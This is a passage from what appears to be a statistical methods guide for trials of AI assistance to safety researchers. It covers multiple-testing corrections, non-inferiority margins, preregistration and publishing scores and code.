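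A second estimate can correct for secret AI use in the unassisted arm. In the earlier example, two of ten unassisted researchers used AI, which reduced a true benefit of 0.8 points to a measured 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by the difference in AI use between the arms (100% − 20%, or 80%) gives 0.8. This works only if the researchers in that arm who used AI admit it and benefited as much as the assisted arm did, so it should not replace the main estimate.

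### Several criteria and the strength of evidence

A study that tests five independent criteria at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive if AI has no effect on any of them. The simplest solution is to name one main outcome in advance, such as the overall score, and treat the other criteria as secondary. The secondary criteria still need a correction for multiple testing.

The Bonferroni correction, which the ideation study used, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. The execution study instead controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The usual method ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts the largest p-value that meets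 its threshold and all smaller ones. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.031, 0.035 and 0.20, Bonferroni accepts only the first result, while this method accepts the first four. Bonferroni is safer for claims that people will act on, and controlling the false discovery rate is better for finding leads for further study.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for p-values below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. By that standard, the ideation study's novelty result for the agent's top-ranked ideas (p = 0.03 over ideas) would be only suggestive. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial of a protocol with volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for studies of how much AI helps people, and that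 researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do.

The stricter threshold would raise the requirement from 65 to 110 outputs per arm, which few safety organisations could afford. But if a study only described its results, without some measure of uncertainty, readers might mistake luck for a benefit of AI assistance. A small study should therefore report the estimated difference with a 95% confidence interval, describe what the AI did, and put little weight on whether the p-value crossed a threshold.

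### Showing that assisted work is not worse

When the goal is to learn whether researchers can use AI to save time without lowering quality, organisers should use a non-inferiority test. They set a margin, the largest loss of quality they would accept, and check whether the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. A non-significant difference doesn't show that quality was maintained, because a small study may miss a large loss.

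With a margin of half a point, an estimated difference of −0.1 rules out an unacceptable loss if its interval runs from −0.4 to 0.2, but not if it runs from −0.6 to 0.4. If AI truly makes no difference, the sample size formula applies with *d* set to the margin, so a half-point margin again requires 65 outputs per arm with five reviews each, and a margin of 0.3 requires 180.

In the ideation study, the agent's top-ranked ideas scored 0.14 points higher overall than the human ideas, and the published standard errors imply an interval from about −0.4 to 0.6. With a half-point margin, this interval would rule out reviewers finding the AI ideas unacceptably worse, though an advantage of half a point also remains possible. The Stanford team did not set such a margin, so this is only an illustration.

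A careless study is more likely to pass this kind of test. If unassisted researchers secretly use AI, or reviewers can't tell good work from bad, the arms will look alike even if AI makes the research worse. Organisers should repeat the analysis without the researchers who broke the rules, and check that reviewers scored outputs with deliberately planted flaws lower than sound ones.

### What to register and what to publish

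Preregistration means filing the plan with a public registry before collecting data. Si and colleagues registered their design and hypotheses, so readers can see that they set out to show a difference in final scores between human and AI ideas and could not confirm it. A safety study should register:

- the main outcome, the smallest difference of interest, and any non-inferiority margin
- the number of outputs and reviews, with the variances assumed
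- the full statistical model, preferably as code that already runs on simulated scores
- the rules for missing outputs, late submissions and excluded reviews
- the secondary criteria and how the analysis corrects for them
- when data collection stops

The last item matters because organisers who keep adding outputs until the result is significant are much more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist. Testing the data five times, at evenly spaced points, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

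After the study, the organisers should publish every score with codes for its reviewer, output, question and arm. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluation datasets often lack persistent rater codes, which makes it impossible to model raters' habits. The organisers should also publish the rubric, the assignment of outputs to reviewers, the analysis code, the source guesses and the number of dropouts from each arm. If the authors agree, they should include the outputs both before and after style normalisation. In a small field, a list of scores can identify a reviewer, so the organisers should obtain consent beforehand and may have to withhold comments.

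*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes between disclosing what was done, sharing the materials, and having an outsider verify them. Verification is worth paying for, because research cited in the guidelines found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. In another cited study, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.

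The guidelines also provide a template for stating a result. With invented numbers, it might read: "Among 37 alignment researchers who had 16 hours per question, access to this AI system raised the average blinded expert score by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.3) compared with working without AI. Longer projects, other questions and newer systems need separate evidence."
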